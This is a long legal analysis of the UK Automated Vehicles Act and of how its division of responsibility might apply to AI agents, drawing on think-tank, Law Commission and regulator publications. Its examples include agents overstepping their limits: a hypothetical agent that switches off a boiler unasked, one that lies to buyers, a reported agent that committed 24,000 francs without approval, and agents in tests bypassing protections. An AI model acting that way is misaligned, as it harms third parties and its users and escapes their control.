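A no-user-in-charge journey is one in which, at any point, the no-user-in-charge feature is engaged or nobody in the vehicle is controlling it. Under the second condition, the operator remains responsible for the journey when a car gets stuck and a remote driver steers it to the side of the road.

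For an operator, overseeing a journey under section 12 means having to meet requirements that the licensing rules impose for that journey, rather than watching it. The Department for Transport compares the role in some respects to that of a bus operator, which knows where its vehicles are and maintains them without a manager on every bus. The department's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* describes the operator's work as "non-driving related tasks", such as keeping vehicles roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns.

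The regulations may add more specific duties. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* suggests that operators could monitor their vehicles' locations, planned journeys, occupants and loads. They might send out support vehicles or speak to passengers remotely. Staff might also identify an object the car cannot recognise or suggest a path around it. That help should not be critical to safety, and the self-driving system should still make the final decision about how to drive. The government has asked how many vehicles one remote assistant should support at a time, which suggests it does not expect each vehicle to need its own watcher.

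Remote driving goes further, because a person outside the vehicle steers and brakes. The government is considering whether to allow it for recovering broken-down vehicles, getting past unusual obstacles or covering routine stretches of road that the system cannot handle. The government is wary of poor connections, video delays and remote drivers who cannot fully sense what is happening around the vehicle.

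Nobody can get a licence yet, because the licensing provisions are not in force. Like an authorised self-driving entity, an operator will have to be competent and of good repute and good financial standing. Officials might ask whether an applicant has misled regulators in any country, become insolvent or failed to comply with regulators' instructions. Regulations will cover applications, fees and appeals, and can attach conditions to individual licences. They can also provide for licences to expire or for the authorities to suspend or withdraw them.

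Ministers may give this work to the traffic commissioners, independent regulators who already license operators of lorries, buses and coaches. An operator that breaks the rules can receive compliance notices, redress notices and monetary penalties. It may contract out maintenance or even remote operations, but it will remain ultimately responsible.

The division of responsibility between the two companies could cause disputes. The Secretary of State cannot issue a notice or penalty to the authorised self-driving entity for a traffic infraction caused wholly by the operator's breach of its licensing requirements. But if a dirty sensor and a software fault together cause a car to run a red light, the entity can still face a notice or penalty, and the operator may also have to answer for poor maintenance.

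### Using a vehicle with neither driver nor operator

The Act backs up this arrangement with a new offence in section 34B of the Road Traffic Act 1988. It is an offence to use a road vehicle in a public place, or to cause or permit someone else to do so, while nobody is controlling it or in position to control it. The use is lawful only if an authorised no-user-in-charge feature is engaged whenever nobody is in position to take control, and a licensed operator oversees the journey.

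The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Under section 34C, it rises to five years if the vehicle causes serious injury and to life if it causes a death. A court must also disqualify a person convicted under section 34C from driving.

An accused person has a defence if they prove they did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that nobody was in position to control the vehicle or that the authorised feature or licensed oversight was missing. This would help a parent who books a driverless taxi for a child, unaware that the operator lost its licence that morning. The taxi company would find the defence much harder to use, since the authorities would normally have notified it of the loss.

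Section 34B also appears to cover a user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat on the motorway. Nobody is then in position to control the car, and the feature driving it is authorised only for use when someone is. The user could hardly claim not to know they had left the driving seat, so they risk prosecution as well as the loss of immunity.

When an authorisation is suspended, a car with a steering wheel can still be driven as an ordinary car. A driverless shuttle has no controls for a person to use, so a company that kept it running would commit the section 34B offence. The Act also requires rules that make accidental misuse less likely. The government suggests that companies might switch off a suspended feature remotely.

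### Calling a car self-driving

A driver who wrongly believes that a car can drive itself may stop watching the road, and will have no immunity if it crashes. Part 4 of the Act therefore creates two marketing offences.

The restriction on words such as "driverless", which starts in January 2027, comes from section 78. That section lets ministers reserve words, expressions, symbols and marks for authorised vehicles. A business commits an offence if it uses a reserved term to promote an unauthorised vehicle to people who might use it on British roads. The same applies to products, including software, sold as equipment for such a vehicle.

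Section 79 prohibits any business communication likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A video of someone reading a newspaper at the wheel could break this rule without using any reserved term. A company cannot defend itself by arguing that its car can drive itself safely and legally, because the Act treats every unauthorised vehicle as unable to do so.

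Both offences carry a maximum of two years in prison, and a company can commit them from anywhere in the world. Directors and managers are also guilty if the offence results from their neglect. This is a lower threshold than the one for senior managers in cases about safety information. A business has a defence to either offence if it passed on another firm's advertisement, had no part in making or supplying the product, and had no reason to suspect a problem.

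### Who answers in each mode

| Matter | Ordinary driving | User-in-charge feature engaged | No-user-in-charge feature engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking traffic rules | The driver, through prosecution or a penalty charge | The authorised self-driving entity, through regulatory sanctions | The authorised self-driving entity, unless the licensed operator's breach was wholly to blame |
| Taking over when the system cannot continue | Not applicable | The user-in-charge, by the end of the transition period | Nobody in the vehicle; the licensed operator must respond |
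| Roadworthiness | The driver | The user-in-charge | Usually the licensed operator, though a private owner may keep some duties |
| Reporting a collision | The driver, to the police where required | The user-in-charge, to the police where required | The licensed operator, to the regulator under current plans |
| Giving the regulator accurate safety information | Not applicable | The authorised self-driving entity | The authorised self-driving entity and the licensed operator |

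## The case for giving users of AI agents the same protection

Parliament excused the user-in-charge partly because a company would answer for the driving instead. Some writers on AI liability want responsibility for AI agents to be divided in a similar way. In *Levels of Autonomy*, a machine-learning workshop paper, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2024) proposed a scale of autonomy for agents and used the Automated Vehicles Act to illustrate it, though they called their analysis preliminary. Three of them then expanded it into *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief for Interface, a European technology think tank, in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The brief makes the most direct case for using the Act as a guide to who should answer for an AI agent.

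### Why liability would follow control

The brief mainly concerns tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation from someone with whom they have no contract. The Act's immunity does not cover such claims, so Interface is applying the reasoning behind that immunity to a different kind of liability.

The argument starts from the idea that liability depends on control. Negligence, the most common basis for a tort claim, requires people to take reasonable care to prevent harm they could foresee. Interface gives the example of a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking, and a customer falls in. The owner is liable because he should have seen the danger and could have closed the hatch. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) likewise lists the ability to control or prevent harm among the factors that help determine who owes a duty of care.

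A highly autonomous agent can work from a vague goal, use outside tools and change its approach when circumstances change. Each of these abilities takes decisions away from the user, and many of those decisions then depend on how the developer built the agent, including which tools it can use and when it must stop and ask. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A firm with a very capable model can still make it seek approval at every step. This strengthens the case against the developer, because the developer chose to leave the user without that control.

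On this argument, liability should also move from users to the companies that could prevent the harm. Otherwise users would pay for harm they could not prevent, and the companies would have less reason to prevent it.

But excusing the user isn't enough. According to *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), if an agent acts in a way that its user did not direct and its maker could not foresee, neither may be responsible. The Law Commission calls this a liability gap, and thinks such gaps are more likely with highly autonomous and adaptive systems. Interface would often hold the companies behind an agent jointly responsible, including those that built the underlying model and those that connected it to other software. A victim would then not have to work out which company made the mistake.

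### The five levels

Interface places agents on a scale based on how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and which outside systems they can reach.

| Level | What distinguishes the agent | Who would answer for harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | It performs a few narrow tasks under substantial oversight. | Mainly the user |
| 3 | Its range of actions is still limited, and it may need the user's approval for steps such as payments. | The user, though responsibility may begin to shift to the developer |
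| 4 | It pursues broad goals, but built-in checks may restrict where it can act or require the user to approve its plans. | Increasingly the developer |
| 5 | It pursues broad goals with very open access to outside systems and little human intervention. | Mainly the developer and provider |

The brief is inconsistent about Level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift away from the user at Levels 3 and 4, but in the main text the user remains responsible at Levels 1 to 3. This matters because an agent that does most of a task alone but asks before spending money could well belong at Level 3.

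An invented example shows how the two ends of the scale differ. Ben is going away for January and wants to save money on heating. He tells a simple agent to switch off his boiler until the 30th, and it does. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins the flat below. Ben decided what the agent would do and when, so he is the obvious person for his neighbour to seek compensation from.

Suppose Ben has a Level 5 agent with access to his accounts and household devices, and tells it to keep his bills as low as possible while he is away. The agent changes his energy tariff, pauses two subscriptions and switches off the boiler. The same pipe bursts. Ben chose the aim, but he neither chose nor knew about the step that caused the flood. On Interface's reasoning, most of the responsibility should fall on the developer, which could have made the agent check the weather forecast or ask Ben first.

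At Level 4, the agent might have shown Ben its plan. If he had approved a plan that clearly included switching off the boiler, his position would be much closer to that of the Level 1 user.

### What the scale is meant to improve

The first claimed benefit is a clearer standard of care. A court considering the flood would have to decide what a reasonable person in Ben's position would have done, with little settled practice to guide it. The levels would direct the court's attention to what Ben could control, such as the wording of his instruction, the systems he let the agent use and any chance he had to intervene. *Position*, a companion paper by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, proposes that courts draw on research into machine learning and human-computer interaction when deciding which harms were foreseeable and who was best placed to prevent them.

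The developer could still argue that nobody expected its agent to switch off a boiler in a cold spell. The Law Commission discusses a similar argument using the example of a household robot that injures an infant for unknown reasons. Even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the victim does not have to show that anyone could have predicted exactly how the harm would happen. But a developer that took all reasonable precautions might not be negligent.

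Interface suggests that strict liability, which applies even to a party that took reasonable care, might suit some agents. Level 5 agents may be risky enough to justify it, as might Level 4 agents with weak built-in checks. Agents at Levels 1 to 3 probably would not qualify.

The second benefit is that firms would have a commercial reason to build better controls. If the law treated all agents alike, a firm would gain little legal advantage from giving users more control. If Level 5 agents carried a higher standard of care, the firm might prefer to offer a Level 3 or 4 agent that asks before making payments. Interface hopes that firms would also build live monitoring, records of the agent's decisions and an emergency stop. The records would also help a victim such as Ben's neighbour, since they could show whether the agent or its user chose to switch off the boiler.

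This incentive could backfire, because a firm could move its agent down the scale by adding approval prompts. That would return responsibility to users whether or not they understood what they were approving. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had a similar worry about car makers writing ever longer terms of use. Interface partly addresses this by calling for oversight that matches what people can reasonably be expected to do, with further safeguards where oversight is likely to fail. A court would need to apply that condition strictly, because adding prompts costs a firm much less than building better safeguards.

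### Less liability, but not immunity

Interface supports a "gradual reduction (though not complete elimination)" of users' liability when they cannot reasonably exercise effective control over an AI agent, which is less protection than the Act gives the user-in-charge. Users would still have to take care in choosing an agent, deciding to deploy it and overseeing it. If Ben had ignored a clear warning not to let the agent manage heating in winter, he might owe his neighbour part of the compensation.

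One reason to stop short of immunity is that people who expect to escape all blame might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. Another is that no authority approves agents before they go on sale, so users must rely more on their own judgement and on what developers tell them.

Interface also acknowledges that the comparison with cars is imperfect. Driving is complicated, but its domain is fairly bounded and its danger to life is obvious. An agent might deal with a boiler, a bank and a landlord in the same afternoon. Autonomy is also difficult to measure, because it depends on an agent's tools, its restrictions and how people use it, as well as the underlying model's capabilities. Researchers have not yet agreed on a realistic test. Some scholars fear that stricter liability would discourage smaller firms, although Interface found no conclusive evidence either way.

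When the brief appeared in April 2025, nobody could show that the Act's rules gave companies the right incentives, protected users from unfair blame or brought victims quick compensation. This still can't be shown, because the user-in-charge rules are not yet in force.

### A scale or a switch

The brief's account of the Act is less convincing. Interface describes reliance on levels of autonomy as a defining feature of the British approach. Engineers and insurers use such levels, but the Act does not use them to allocate responsibility. Each condition in section 46, such as an authorised feature being engaged, is either met or not.

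A user-in-charge who takes the wheel becomes a driver at once, even though the car is just as capable as before. Interface also describes the handover as a gradual transfer of liability, but the user keeps full immunity until the transition period ends.

Interface also reverses the meaning of one of the Act's central terms. It writes that users are liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle, and compares them with people who direct agents at Levels 1 to 3. The Act gives the immunity to users-in-charge. Interface gets this right when it describes the Act's two modes, but wrongly adds that the company is criminally responsible for the car's driving. Under the Act, the company faces regulatory sanctions instead.

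These mistakes do not defeat the argument about control. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission also reasoned from what a person could be expected to notice and prevent. Parliament turned that reasoning into a rule that motorists can apply before they look away from the road. Under a sliding scale, Ben might not learn how much protection he had until a court assessed his agent after the flood.

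A scale does have an advantage in compensation cases, because a civil court can divide damages between several parties, whereas a criminal court must convict or acquit. A civil court could make the developer pay most of the neighbour's loss and Ben the rest. Interface's proposal may therefore suit tort better than a copy of the Act's immunity would, even though it is a loose reading of the Act.

A closer copy of the UK rule would need a regulator to authorise an agent's mode for particular tasks. Ben's agent might have a mode for changing energy tariffs within a spending limit, and he would be excused for what it did while that mode was on. Switching off the boiler would be outside the mode, so the agent's design should prevent it. The five levels could help the regulator decide which modes to authorise. Interface asks whether Level 5 agents should need authorisation for some high-risk or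 open-ended uses.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper about autonomy in computer systems, suggests that even the engineering levels for car automation are less of a smooth scale than they appear. A Level 4 car is fully autonomous only within limits on location, weather and road conditions that humans have set. Unlike a Level 3 car, it must be able to reach a safe state with no human available, but it need not drive better. Even a hypothetical Level 5 car would not choose its passenger's destination. Ben's instruction to reduce his bills is much less definite than a destination, so it is harder to tell which of the agent's choices were really Ben's.

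### The regulators' scale

UK regulators have published a five-level scale of their own. It appears in the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members regulate competition, financial services, data protection and communications. The levels are:

- a tool, which does only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document;
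- an assistant, which plans a few steps and uses approved tools but leaves execution to the user;
- an operator, which completes a limited task, such as an expense claim, once the user authorises it;
- a collaborator, which starts and coordinates work without constant prompting but needs approval for high-impact decisions;
- an autonomous actor, which makes decisions and manages resources with little human help.

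The forum cites Feng and colleagues, who named their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Operator" means the user in their scale and the agent in the forum's, and neither meaning matches the Act's licensed operator.

In March 2026, the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and considered the top two levels still largely theoretical. Its scale doesn't match Interface's exactly, but the comparison suggests that few products then in use would have clearly reached the levels at which Interface wants most liability to shift away from the user. Agents have improved considerably since then, so more products are probably reaching those levels.

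The more important difference is that the DRCF uses its levels to describe the technology, and does not reduce anyone's liability as autonomy rises. It says that a system's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance", so a firm cannot wait until its agent reaches Level 3 or 4 before accepting its legal duties. This gives some support to holding providers accountable, but it does not settle what a private user such as Ben owes to a neighbour. The paper also explores possible developments rather than stating policy.

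### Classifying the step instead of the agent

An agent may follow close instructions for one part of a task and act alone for the next, so a single level is only a rough guide to control. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) avoids this problem by classifying the particular step that caused the harm. Its proposal comes from American tort law, not the British Act, but it also ties liability to control.

One of Yao's examples is a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

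Yao would have a court use the agent's log to answer four questions. Did the user set an overall aim? Does a chain of steps connect that aim to the harmful act? Was the act within the agent's permissions? And did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one with legal consequences or effects on other people, without asking for confirmation?

The Davos sponsorship served Heyneman's aim, but he had not approved it. Yao compares him to a client who specifies a result and leaves the methods to an independent contractor. Such a client is generally not liable if the contractor's methods are wrongful. The developer or another company behind the agent might be liable if it had set no spending cap or confirmation step. If an agent abandoned the user's aim altogether, the user would not be liable and the developer would face strict product liability.

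In Ben's case, this approach would treat the boiler as a means of reducing his bills. The court would mainly have to decide whether the agent should have asked before doing something that could damage someone else's home. It could do that without deciding whether the agent was at Level 4 or Level 5.

Yao also considers users who deliberately switch an agent to an autonomous mode. If that choice is informed and specific, it could increase the user's share of the blame, but it would not excuse a design that let the agent take serious legal steps without further checks. Under the Act, by contrast, switching on an authorised feature protects the user. Authorisation helps explain the difference, because a motorist who engages the feature relies on an official decision that it can drive safely, whereas the user of an agent has only the provider's assurances.

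According to Yao, a California law known as AB 316 also prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a complete defence. A user could still argue that they had taken reasonable care.

Others find the Act's treatment of companies more useful than its immunity for users. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act physically, urges policymakers to define roles like the authorised self-driving entity to make clear who is responsible for a system's operation. This would identify a company to pursue but leave open how far to excuse the person who gave the instruction.

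Another objection is that users of autonomous systems do have control. A contributor to a statement on liability for AI harms told the Law Gazette that in practice there is usually "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose", and that in most real cases the decision to use it, or not to use it, causes the harm. On that view, Ben exercised control when he gave the agent access to his boiler. But the contributor also said that consultation respondents had asked what happens when someone reasonably decides to deploy an AI system and it causes harm anyway.

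## The case that existing law already makes firms answerable

Interface wants responsibility to move from users to companies as agents become more autonomous. Britain's regulators have mostly said instead that companies already have legal duties when they sell or use AI agents, and that an agent's autonomy does not remove those duties. If the regulators are right, there is less need for a new legal role like the authorised self-driving entity.

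The regulators have not ruled out new law. *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, does not favour sweeping new rules for now and thinks they may be "heavy-handed". The regulators' case that existing law already makes firms answerable is much stronger for an agent that a business uses to deal with its customers than for one that acts for a consumer towards other people.

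### When a business uses the agent

On 9 March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Its main rule is that a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA was still referring companies to this guidance in late November.

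Suppose a shop gives customers 60 days to return goods, but its AI refund agent applies a 30-day limit and refuses a return on day 45. The shop has broken its own terms, as it would have if an employee had misread the policy. The customer doesn't need to find out who built the agent or why it made the mistake.

Under the guidance, businesses should train and test an agent before using it, so that it respects cancellation rights, avoids misleading people and obtains any consent the law requires. They should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect the customers' decisions. Once the agent is in use, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review what it tells customers. The business should fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

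These steps make a breach less likely, but the CMA does not present them as an excuse. If the agent does something illegal, the business is still responsible.

Self-driving cars needed a new company role because they have no human driver for traffic law to hold responsible. Consumer law already holds traders responsible, and a shop that replaces its staff with software is still a trader.

The CMA also assumes in its guidance that the business will supervise the agent, with a "human in the loop" who actively checks its decisions. A business can pay someone to do that. A private individual who uses an agent to save time is more like a user-in-charge than like a shop, because checking every decision would use up the time saved.

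The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer protection law and can make it compensate the consumers affected. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide, without first going to court, whether a business has broken the law. *Direct consumer enforcement*, by the CMA's head of consumer protection (Cochrane, 2026), reports that in the six months or so to mid-October 2026 the CMA opened six investigations, bringing the total under the new powers to 20, and settled seven cases. Over the same period it ordered more than £2.3 million in redress and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. These sums are modest for a large technology company, but they show that the CMA is using its powers.

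One of the guidance's examples is similar to a consumer's own agent. A business runs a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The business should make clear how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and whether it has links with suppliers. The customer still decides whether to buy, and the guidance doesn't discuss an agent that also signs the contract.

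### When the agent works for a consumer

The CMA discussed that possibility in a research paper published the same day, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). The paper describes a possible shift from using tools to "delegating outcomes", in which an agent might watch prices, switch suppliers and make payments with little involvement from its user.

One concern in the paper is that the agent may not be a "faithful servant". A provider could design it to favour products that earn the provider more but suit the user less, and the user might never notice. The CMA thinks existing law probably covers this, because an agent that steers, pressures or misleads consumers in a way that harms their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. The CMA has already used consumer law against websites that made false claims of urgency, and it argues that the effect on consumers' decisions matters more than the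 novelty of the technology.

Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*, another law firm's commentary, similarly describes the CMA's starting point as being that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision directly or delegates it to a bot. Applying it may still be awkward. If a seller's website makes a false claim and Ben's agent relies on it, Ben never sees the claim. A court would have to decide whether the seller misled Ben through his agent. It seems sensible to conclude that the seller did, but the law developed around people who read the advertisement themselves.

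The CMA became more specific on 24 November 2026, the day Meta launched Muse in the UK. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers of personal AI agents will always know far more than their customers about how the product works and what could go wrong. They are therefore responsible for understanding those risks and acting on them. In practice, a provider should:

- describe the agent in a way that matches how it really works;
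- explain its risks and limitations when people sign up, and give them the right information at the right time as they use it;
- explain what could follow from giving the agent more access or more autonomy;
- make the agent easy to control, and make clear what effect each choice will have;
- keep its terms fair and consistent with its marketing, with no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

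The last of these could matter a great deal to users. Suppose the provider of Ben's agent advertises that the agent will look after his bills while he is away, but its terms make him responsible for checking every action. Under the CMA's approach, the provider would find it hard to defend blaming Ben for not checking when its own advertising had encouraged him to stop.

A user-in-charge's immunity does not depend on the manufacturer's terms of use. Consumer law gives the user less certainty, because someone has to judge whether a term is fair.

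Muse provides some evidence that this approach can produce results. Meta told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the launch, and after discussions Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not say which terms had changed, and it did not approve the product. It was still in discussions with Meta and planned to review closely how Muse works in practice.

Existing law has the advantage of speed. The CMA used it to get changes to Muse's terms within weeks, whereas the user-in-charge rules have taken eight years so far and are still not in force.

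### What the four regulators have said together

The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (still known as the ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers their work on personal AI agents, their plans to cooperate and how existing legal frameworks apply. Loosemore summarises it as a reminder that the law still applies to AI agents, especially to companies that offer them to consumers.

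On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter from the same four regulators to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI. The letter reports on their joint work and sets out what they expect of firms bringing personal agents to market, including talking to regulators "early and openly" before launch. Some firms had done so, but according to the passage Loosemore quotes, engagement "has not been consistently early or open" across the regulators.

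That complaint shows a weakness in relying on existing law. Consumer law doesn't require the provider of an agent to get the CMA's approval before launch, whereas a car maker's customers get the user-in-charge's immunity only after the government has examined and authorised the vehicle. A cooperative provider may change its terms in advance, as Meta did, but the CMA may not learn about another provider's terms until people are using the product.

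The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on the day Muse launched. It sets out the regulator's expectations for technology providers and social media platforms, as well as financial firms, that want to develop or deploy agentic products in financial services. The FCA's main powers are over the firms it authorises. An agent that moves money may come from a company that has never thought of itself as a financial firm, and publishing expectations doesn't by itself give the FCA power over that company. The FCA had also called for wider powers in mid-2026. It therefore holds that firms must obey the existing rules, without saying that those rules are sufficient.

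The ICO, which regulates data protection, has taken a similarly mixed position. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) describes the ICO's announcement of 8 October. The ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute after reports that agents in tests had bypassed protections and reached external systems. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Ten of the largest model developers had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data.

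In the same announcement, the ICO acknowledged that the way companies train large models makes it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising the limits of the law with the government. That problem concerns how companies build models more than what agents do for their users, but the ICO's position shows that a regulator can insist on existing law while doubting that it fits the technology.

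The ICO also asked for evidence on agents by 20 November, to help it write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists agent security, logging and who counts as the "controller" among the call's six themes. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it has most of the legal duties. With a personal agent, Ben might decide the purpose while the provider decides almost everything else. The ICO is asking which party the law should treat as being in control, much as Parliament had to ask about cars.

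### When the agent harms someone else

A consumer's agent involves at least two relationships. The CMA's November statement covers the one between the provider and the user in some detail. The CMA has said much less about the relationship between the user and everyone the agent deals with or affects, such as sellers, neighbours and public bodies.

| Situation | Who is responsible, on the CMA's account | What remains uncertain |
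|---|---|---|
| A shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund | The shop, as if an employee had refused it | Very little |
| A consumer's agent steers its user towards a worse deal because the seller pays commission | Probably the provider | Whether the user will notice, and can prove it |
| A consumer's agent floods a neighbour's flat | The CMA does not say | Whether the neighbour can recover from the provider, the user or both |
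| A consumer's agent gives false information to a public body | The CMA does not say | Whether the user faces repayment or a penalty |

The Ada Lovelace Institute has challenged the idea that existing law is enough. In *The Regulation of Delegation* (December 2025), which includes legal analysis by the law firm AWO, the institute examined scenarios in which AI assistants cause harm and found that the laws a victim might rely on either failed or were uncertain.

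A company can have legal duties that do not help the victim, as Ben's case shows. Suppose the provider did everything the CMA asks. It advertised the agent accurately, warned Ben that mistakes could be expensive and gave him a simple setting to require his approval before the agent changed anything in his home. Ben left the setting off, and the agent switched off the boiler and caused the flood.

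The provider may well have treated Ben fairly. But the neighbour was never its customer, and most of the CMA's requirements concern what a provider tells its customers and what it lets them control. The neighbour would need a private claim, such as negligence. The Law Commission's 2025 paper and a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that explains how English law applies to new technology, both deal with such claims.

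The Automated Vehicles Act avoids this difficulty by letting the regulator act on the car's behaviour alone and order the company to compensate road users who never bought anything from it.

Consumer law has a similar effect when a shop uses an agent, because it treats the agent's conduct as the shop's. The CMA has not said that the conduct of Ben's agent towards his neighbour counts as the provider's. Without such a rule, the regulators can show that the provider has duties, but not that it must answer for everything its agent does.

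The regulators have a good reply. The CMA expects providers to make their customers' safety, security and interests central to an agent's design, and to keep them central after launch. A burst pipe harms Ben too, so a provider that made its agent check the weather forecast to protect his home would also protect the flat below. Many precautions work this way, so enforcing duties to customers may prevent a good deal of harm to strangers.

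This reply fails when the customer gains from the harm. Suppose Ben asks his agent to sell his old bicycle for as much as possible, and the agent tells buyers that the bicycle has never been in a crash. The claim is false, and Ben never told the agent to make it or gave it that information. He gets a better price, and the buyer gets a bicycle with a cracked frame. A duty to look after customers' interests gives the buyer little protection here, because the customer is Ben and he benefited from the false claim.

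An agent that fills in a benefit claim wrongly could leave its user owing money to the state, and the department that paid the benefit is not a trader selling to a consumer. Loosemore argues that the rules for agents in public services should not become a subset of the rules for shopping, where the regulators have concentrated.

Even a victim with a good legal claim may struggle to prove it. The CMA's research paper notes that an agent may reach a result through many steps that are difficult to observe or explain, which makes an unfair outcome harder to understand, challenge or put right. It also says that agents raise new questions about whether current consumer protection tools and frameworks are fit for purpose. The CMA wrote this in March, eight months before Muse arrived in the UK, when it thought most consumer agents were still narrow and cautious.

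### What the user still owes

In its November statement, the CMA also advises consumers to think about how much autonomy they want to give an agent, check its settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and set permissions and approvals to match the risks they are prepared to accept. It says they might start with the most limited mode and let the agent do more as they get used to it.

This is sensible advice, but it does not settle what happens to people who ignore it. The CMA gives the supplier the duty to explain and provide controls, and only encourages the customer to use them. It also refers to the risks that the customer is willing to accept, but Ben's willingness to risk his own bank balance does not entitle him to accept the risk of a flood on his neighbour's behalf. If the neighbour sued him, her lawyer might use the CMA's advice as evidence of what a careful user would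 have done.

The CMA's advice covers how users of agents can reduce their risk but, unlike the Act, does not define where their responsibility ends.

Data protection law comes closer to the Act's division of responsibility. It does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities, but a company that provides the means for those activities can still have duties under it. If Ben's agent searches his messages for a plumber's number, Ben probably has no duties as a controller, but the provider may have several. The exemption is narrow and concerns only personal data, so it would not help Ben with the boiler or the bicycle.

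The comparison with employees could work against users. The CMA holds a business responsible for an agent that another company built, because the business chose to use it. The same reasoning would make Ben, a private individual, the employer, because he chose the agent, gave it a task and benefited from its work.

The CMA has not applied the comparison in this way, and the rest of its guidance suggests a reason not to. The CMA expects a business to train and test its agent, have an experienced person review its work, and correct it quickly when it goes wrong. Ben can do almost none of this. He can change the settings or stop using the agent, but only the provider can find out whether it has switched off other people's boilers and fix the fault.

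## The case that users should answer for what they delegate

The CMA compares businesses' AI agents to employees, but some legal scholars reason similarly about individual users. They see a person who sends an AI agent to do something as closer to an employer, or to a client who appoints a representative, than to a passenger. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) develops much of this case through an economic analysis of mainly American tort law. The article uses "deployer" for anyone who puts an agent to work, from a doctor who uses one to analyse scans to a client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool. Herbosch writes that for many of them, relying on the technology is "an active choice".

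### More like an employer than a passenger

Four features of the user's position support the comparison. The user picks the goal, which Yao calls the "what" of the task, and leaves the "how" to the agent. The user also grants access. *Delegation Rights* (2026) explains that an agent working inside someone's accounts has only the authority the account holder gives it. The user takes the benefit too, and Herbosch thinks it reasonable to assume that people who choose to rely on an agent expect to gain from it. Finally, the user can decline to delegate. The client in Herbosch's example could have kept the lawyer and used the AI tool for extra input.

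Most of this is also true of a user-in-charge. Anna chose where to go, enjoyed the free time and could have driven herself, yet Parliament decided she should not answer for the car's speeding. But Anna only gave her car a destination, whereas the user of an agent may give it access to an email account and a bank card, and let it act in their name.

In agency law, an agent is someone with authority to create legal relations between another person, the principal, and third parties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal confers, from ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party reasonably to rely on it. A hotel that receives a booking from a customer's email address, paid for with the customer's card, has good reason to believe the customer wants the room. Principals who try to avoid being bound usually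 argue that the agency relationship never existed or that the agent exceeded its authority.

Users could argue that an AI agent is not legally their agent, because a legal agent has to agree to act and software cannot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses Indian law, accepts this point but gives weight to what the deployer did, such as configuring the agent and giving it credentials. Under this approach, an order that the agent places within its scope binds the deployer.

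In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) consider it a mistake to equate software with a human agent. A human agent extends the principal's legal personality, while software is a tool that extends what a person can do. They also fear that treating software as a legal person could help companies avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Calling an AI agent a tool does not free its user from responsibility, because people can be liable for using tools carelessly.

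The comparison with an employer is harsher on users. Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. The same rule would make Ben answer for the flooded flat however well he had chosen and instructed his agent. Herbosch considers vicarious liability misplaced for AI agents and strict liability too inflexible for deployers. English law currently rules out vicarious liability for AI. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the July 2026 statement in which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasons that nobody can be vicariously liable for what AI does, because AI is not a legal person. Yao compares the user to an independent contractor's client, which would also spare many users liability. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats agency law as a useful guide to when someone should be liable,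 without applying it directly.

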